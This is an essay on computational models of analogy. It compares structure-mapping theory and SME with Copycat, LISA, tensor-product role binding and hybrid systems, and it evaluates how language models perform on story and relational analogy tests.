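Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that such programs skip the hardest part of analogy. They argued that analogy depends on high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, and that this process can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle. They criticized BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Morrison and Dietrich (1995) explain in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* that BACON received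 exactly the data it needed, whereas Kepler had to work out which data mattered. Chalmers and colleagues called this "20-20 hindsight" and accused SME of it too. They also argued, in a passage Harkness extracts in *Salient Sentence Summary*, that anyone describing a case for SME makes many somewhat arbitrary choices, and that the results are highly sensitive to those choices.

Their alternative was Copycat, a program for letter puzzles such as the one in which abc changes to abd. Copycat starts with a sparse description of the strings and adds to it while comparing them, so its description of one string depends on the others in the puzzle.

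In their reply, Forbus and colleagues pointed out that SME's descriptions usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and that other programs had written some of these descriptions. One such program, PHINEAS, learned physics by analogy. Given the temperature changes of a hot brick in cold water, which it had no theory to explain, it retrieved a case of liquid flow and used SME to propose a similar process for heat. It then checked the proposal against its other knowledge, which could lead to further matching.

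| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Relational predicates available | 26 | 174 |
| General rules | 24 | 64 |
| Relations in a sample problem | 15 | 88 |

These counts rebut the complaint that SME works only on tiny descriptions, but a large description can be tailored as carefully as a small one. The more persuasive part of the reply is that the objection also applies to Copycat. Its designers decided in advance which concepts could match and how easily, which is another way of building in the answer.

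Forbus and colleagues also deny that perception and comparison are inseparable. In one experiment, people said an ambiguous drawing of a creature had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Comparison evidently affects how people describe what they see, but the two processes could take turns, as they do in PHINEAS. Biologists learn a lot by studying the heart and lungs separately, even though these organs depend on each other.

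Morrison and Dietrich concluded that the two sides were explaining different things. Structure-mapping explains how someone understands an analogy between two cases they can already represent, while high-level perception concerns how they build those representations. This seems right, but it means that the theory is incomplete. That gap has since narrowed. Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades SME has worked mostly on descriptions from other systems. One of these, CogSketch, describes drawings automatically, and a model built on it scored in the 61st percentile on Raven's progressive matrices, a standard test of reasoning with visual patterns.

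A language model builds its own representation of the text it receives, so the criticism about hand-coding doesn't apply. Like Copycat, it can represent one case differently depending on the other. But in the models whose internal activity researchers have studied, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first story can affect how the model represents the words of the second, but not the reverse. This is another reason to test both orders.

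The experiments still work without this assumption, because a researcher can write relations into a story without writing them into the model. But it becomes harder to tell whether a model failed because it misaligned two plots or because it misunderstood one of them. Khojasteh and colleagues found misunderstandings when they had small models break stories into events. One model wrote that a worker had just graduated, when in the story a neighbour had. In another story, a husband realised that his wife was good to be with, and the model added that he decided to stay with her. Researchers can catch such mistakes by asking the model about each story separately before asking it to compare them.

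### Attributes and relations

Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations depends on how a person construes a situation, not on logic alone. She conceded that LARGE implies a comparison and that a relation can be rewritten as an attribute. Forbus and colleagues give the example of a red ball, which the same person might represent as RED(ball) on one occasion and as COLOUR(ball) = red on another. These two representations can match different things.

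A language model's activity at the word "hunter" is a list of numbers that doesn't specify how many arguments the concept takes. "Hunter" looks like an attribute of a man, but it also implies a relation between him and what he hunts. If a model treats two stories about hunters as similar, it could be responding to the kind of person or to what that person does to animals. Lee and colleagues had this difficulty when they searched models for information about attributes, because their measure also counted facts that Gentner would call relations.

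This matters little for the hawk stories. They contrast an eagle with a country, and one order of causes with another, so researchers don't have to decide whether HUNTER is an attribute. It matters more for short word analogies, where a single word may carry both kinds of information. For these, a researcher could ask people who don't know the theory to classify what the items have in common, as Gentner did with comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb." The researcher could then describe how people understand the items without assuming that the model divides them the same way.

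### Identical relations and graded similarity

Gentner required matching relations to be identical, at least after recoding, because explaining their similarity by similar components leads to a regress, in which the similarity of those components also needs explaining. Embeddings avoid this regress without requiring identical relations. "Chase" and "pursue" have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts, so their cosine similarity doesn't depend on comparing components of their meanings.

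The regress argument therefore doesn't rule out graded similarity, but a cosine score doesn't show in what respect two relations are alike. Khojasteh and colleagues found that "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" can receive a high similarity score because they share words, even though only the first is a happy ending.

Breaking relations into parts gives more information. Suppose that Fred is louder than Gina, and Bruno is bigger than Peewee. LOUDER and BIGGER are different predicates, so SME can't match them. Forbus and colleagues show that it can if the descriptions are more detailed:

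- GREATER(LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina))
- GREATER(SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee))

GREATER now matches GREATER, which pairs loudness with size. This also explains why a megaphone for Gina would correspond to stilts for Peewee. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "louder" and "bigger" wouldn't explain that correspondence, even if it were high.

Copycat allows non-identical concepts to match if its designers have linked them. Forbus and colleagues show the limits of this with a puzzle. If abc changes to abd, should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? SME could find the Mars answer by pairing order in the alphabet with order from the sun, but Copycat could do so only if someone had already linked those two orders. Embeddings remove the need for such links because they give a similarity for any two words. But the matcher then needs some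 limit on what can correspond, or everything would match everything else.

People may have to learn to represent the same relation identically in different cases. In a study by Laura Kotovsky and Gentner, four-year-olds had to decide whether black-grey-black went with big-little-big or with an alternative such as big-big-little. At first they chose at random. They could learn to see the match after intensive practice with one dimension at a time, or after learning a word for a pattern such as symmetry. Forbus and colleagues suggest that children start with idiosyncratic descriptions and gradually make them uniform. Training on language might also make a model's representations approximately uniform. The concept vectors that Opiełka and colleagues extracted for one relation were similar across languages, but not identical.

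Story experiments depend on people agreeing that two plots have the same relations, not on a model containing identical symbols. But cosine similarity is not a reliable test of whether relations match, because a high score can come from the same relation, opposite relations or shared wording.

### One-to-one correspondence

SME rejects any mapping that gives an item two partners. Language models have no such built-in rule. An attention head can draw on several earlier tokens at once, and several later tokens can draw on the same earlier one. A model might still learn to pair items one to one.

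*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, by Alessio Donvito and Antonio Lieto, goes further and argues that the missing constraint is evident in models' answers. The review cites a benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies, on which GPT-4 and similar models often chose wrong answers that were close in meaning to the right ones. It also cites Musker and colleagues, who found that models' answers became unstable when the prompt changed or distractions were added. Donvito and Lieto take this instability as indirect evidence that models lack both one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity, since superficial changes should not affect stable roles.

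They then score each system on six constraints, four from structure-mapping and two from a rival theory that treats metaphors as statements about categories. Each constraint counts fully or not at all.

| Constraint | Weight | SME | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one correspondence | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Parallel connectivity | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Systematicity | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Inference | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
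| Forming a category | 0.3 | No | No |
| Selecting properties | 0.1 | No | No |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The ranking stayed the same when Donvito and Lieto raised or lowered each weight by 30%, but this check doesn't cover the yes-or-no judgements, which matter more. Donvito and Lieto score systematicity as absent in language models, even though they describe it as an open question. Counting it as present would raise the models' total from 0.1 to 0.4. They also apply different standards to different constraints. They say that models don't carry out inference as the theory defines it, but they give models credit for inference because the outputs are equivalent.

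Unstable answers are also weak evidence that role mappings are missing. One-to-one correspondence applies within an interpretation, and a comparison can have more than one interpretation. Forbus and colleagues discuss two pictures, one of a robot repairing something and one of a person repairing a robot. People may pair the two robots because they look alike, or pair the repairing robot with the person because both are doing repairs. They don't mix the two interpretations, and SME produces both. Someone who switched between them would give unstable answers without violating one-to-one correspondence.

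People's answers are unstable too. Markman and Gentner's students chose by role much more often just after rating how similar the pictures were, and the irrelevant row in Musker and colleagues' puzzles lowered accuracy for both people and models. By Donvito and Lieto's reasoning, these people would lack role mappings too. Even SME gives a different mapping if its description of a case changes, so a model could change its answer for the same reason if it read a reworded story differently.

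It would be more direct to ask a model for the correspondences themselves. Take "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." A researcher could present this in several wordings and ask which animal in the second sentence corresponds to each animal in the first. Three possible replies show how the two constraints come apart:

| Partner of Fido | Partner of Fluffy | One-to-one? | Roles match? |
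|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy | Squeaky | Yes | Yes |
| Squeaky | Fluffy | Yes | No |
| Fluffy | Fluffy | No | No |

A model that alternated between the replies in the top two rows would be unstable, and half of its replies would pair a chaser with an animal being chased, but it would never break one-to-one correspondence by giving two animals the same partner. Only the reply in the bottom row does that. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't distinguish these cases.

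The one-to-one constraint is also less absolute than SME suggests. Petersen and colleagues describe a rival theory by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard in which one-to-one correspondence is a preference that other considerations can outweigh. Whether a mapping is one-to-one also depends on how someone divides the cases into objects. The solar system has eight planets and a hydrogen atom has one electron, so a one-to-one mapping between them has to treat the planets as a group or include only one of them.

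The assumption therefore fails as a description of how language models work. It is still a prediction about their answers, which the Fido test could check. Donvito and Lieto's evidence also comes from models no newer than GPT-4o.

### Does the theory need symbols at all?

In a footnote to the hawk study, Gentner and colleagues call their definition of analogy an "ideal competence model" and place it at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level. A theory at this level describes what a system computes and why, but not the procedure it uses or the hardware that carries it out. For example, an abacus and a pocket calculator work differently, but the same theory of addition defines the correct answer for both.

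On this reading, the predicates are a notation for stating what a good analogy preserves, and a language model doesn't have to contain them. Forbus and colleagues likewise say that the theory is independent of any particular program, and they give a reason for each constraint. One-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity ensure that an analogy gives definite inferences, and systematicity favours analogies that support more inferences. These reasons apply to any system that reasons by analogy, whether it uses symbols, neurons or numbers.

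The competence reading preserves most of the tests, but it makes failures easier to excuse. Psychologists attribute some human errors to limits of memory or attention instead of a lack of competence, and a model's defenders can do the same. Webb and colleagues blamed GPT-4's errors on trouble with counting, and tested that explanation by letting the model write code. Without such a test, defenders could explain away any wrong answer.

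Some of the theory's claims are also about the steps people follow when they think, so they don't transfer to language models. For example, people accept "Some bulldozers are salesmen" when they have only half a second to judge it. This is evidence about the order of steps in human thinking, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of those steps. It also has no obvious equivalent of the two stages in MAC/FAC, the model of how people recall past cases.

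Donvito and Lieto could accept all this and keep their low score, because they are asking whether a system explains human thought. They compare language models to aeroplanes, which fly without showing how birds do it. A model could likewise pass every behavioural test of analogy and still explain poorly how people pass them.

### Binding roles in a neural network

Distributed representations can also record who did what to whom. Suppose two numbers represent each animal, with Fido as (1, 2) and Fluffy as (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whether Fido chased Fluffy or Fluffy chased Fido. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed solving this problem with the tensor product. His method gives each role a list of numbers too, and binds an object to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other.

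Let the chaser's role be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of the animal being chased be (−0.8, 0.6). The bindings for "Fido chased Fluffy" are:

Fido ⊗ chaser = [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6]

Fluffy ⊗ chased = [−2.4, 1.8; −0.8, 0.6]

Each pair of square brackets contains a grid, with a semicolon between its two rows. Adding the grids gives the representation of the whole statement:

[−1.8, 2.6; 0.4, 2.2]

No number in this grid belongs to Fido or Fluffy alone, but the roles are still recoverable. To find the chaser, multiply each row by the chaser's list and add the results:

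- (−1.8 × 0.6) + (2.6 × 0.8) = 1
- (0.4 × 0.6) + (2.2 × 0.8) = 2

The result is (1, 2), which represents Fido. "Fluffy chased Fido" would produce a different grid, and the same calculation would return Fluffy. If a second grid represents "Fluffy chased Squeaky" with the same role lists, calculating the chaser from the original grid and from this one gives Fido and Fluffy, which are the partners that parallel connectivity requires.

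The answer is exact because the two role lists are at right angles and have length 1. If they were not at right angles, the calculation would return a blend of the two animals. The grids also grow quickly when statements are nested. If an object takes 100 numbers and a role takes 10, a binding takes 1,000. Making the whole statement an argument of CAUSE means binding it to another role, which takes 10,000. A language model's lists have a fixed size, so it would have to compress such structures.

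Tensor products therefore show that a distributed representation can have roles, but not that language models use tensor products. Yang and colleagues found activity that represented a token's role partly separately from the token, which would fit a tensor-product scheme but also many others.

LISA, which John Hummel and Keith Holyoak published in 1997, binds objects to roles by timing instead. It represents both as patterns over shared units that stand for features of meaning. To represent "Fido chased Fluffy", LISA alternates between activating the units for Fido and the chaser together and activating those for Fluffy and the animal being chased. Each burst of activity spreads through the shared units to similar objects and roles in the other case. Items that are repeatedly active together develop a connection, and rival connections compete, which pushes the result towards one-to-one correspondence.

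LISA can keep only a few bindings apart at once, so it must process a complex case in pieces. Gentner and Forbus group it with the programs that select a structure in one case before comparing it with the other. LISA shows that a neural network can satisfy much of structure-mapping theory if its designers give it a way to bind roles. But the objection about hand-built descriptions still applies, because LISA can't take in ordinary text directly, as Khojasteh and colleagues note.

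### Hybrid systems

Language models process text easily but have no built-in rule for alignment, while SME has such a rule but can't easily process text. Several researchers have therefore combined the two. According to Gentner and Forbus, one version of SME uses embeddings when scoring matches, and another project uses language models alongside a symbolic system that learns by reading. The program FAME uses a language model to extract the relations between entities, then searches for a good one-to-one mapping.

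YARN, the system that Khojasteh and colleagues tested on stories, is also a hybrid, since it pairs events that a language model has rewritten more abstractly. With Qwen3-8B, YARN got 17% of the StoryAnalogy questions right when it paired the events as written, below the 25% expected from guessing. Abstract descriptions raised this to 41%, and adding a label for each event's part in the story, such as "struggle" or "gain", raised it to 46%, the system's best score.

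On the proverb stories, however, accuracy on far analogies stayed below 50% even with these abstractions and labels. When Qwen3-8B was asked only to match the events and choose, without reasoning step by step, it scored 52%, which is close to guessing.

The way YARN scores a mapping may be part of the problem. For events a and b in one story and c and d in the other, the basic score is:

score = ½ · [cos(a, c) + cos(b, d)]

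YARN's score measures how similar a is to c, and b to d. It doesn't compare the relation between a and b with the relation between c and d. If a causes b in one story but d causes c in the other, the score is the same as if c caused d. The labels may add some information about causes, because they distinguish outcomes from other events, but models often assigned them wrongly. YARN therefore enforces one-to-one correspondence but not systematicity.

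Another version did better than guessing on all four kinds of proverb item. It reduced each story to a single phrase and compared the phrases, so it had nothing to align. This works because stories with the same proverb have the same message, even when their events don't correspond. For example, one analogous pair contrasts faithful children with unfaithful ones, making the same point through opposite outcomes.

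Khojasteh and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the stories as separate sentences. It chose correctly on 88% of near analogies when asked to infer each story's message, but on only 52% when asked to match the stories' events. The researchers conclude that inferring a message is not the same as reasoning by analogy. The instruction to match events may also be harder for a small model to follow, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a correct choice as proof of alignment.

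Gentner and Forbus wrote in 2025 that it "remains an open question" whether generative AI can do analogical processing without being combined with a symbol system. They have a stake in the answer because they propose their own models as a technology for AI. A hybrid that solved every story wouldn't settle the question, since its success might come from the language model, the matching program or the combination. Researchers would need to test the language model alone on the same items. The answer also depends on what counts as analogical processing. Behavioural tests can answer the question if it means choosing and extending analogies by their relations. If it means aligning explicit structures, researchers would have to find those structures inside a model, and so far they have looked only in models much smaller than the leading ones.
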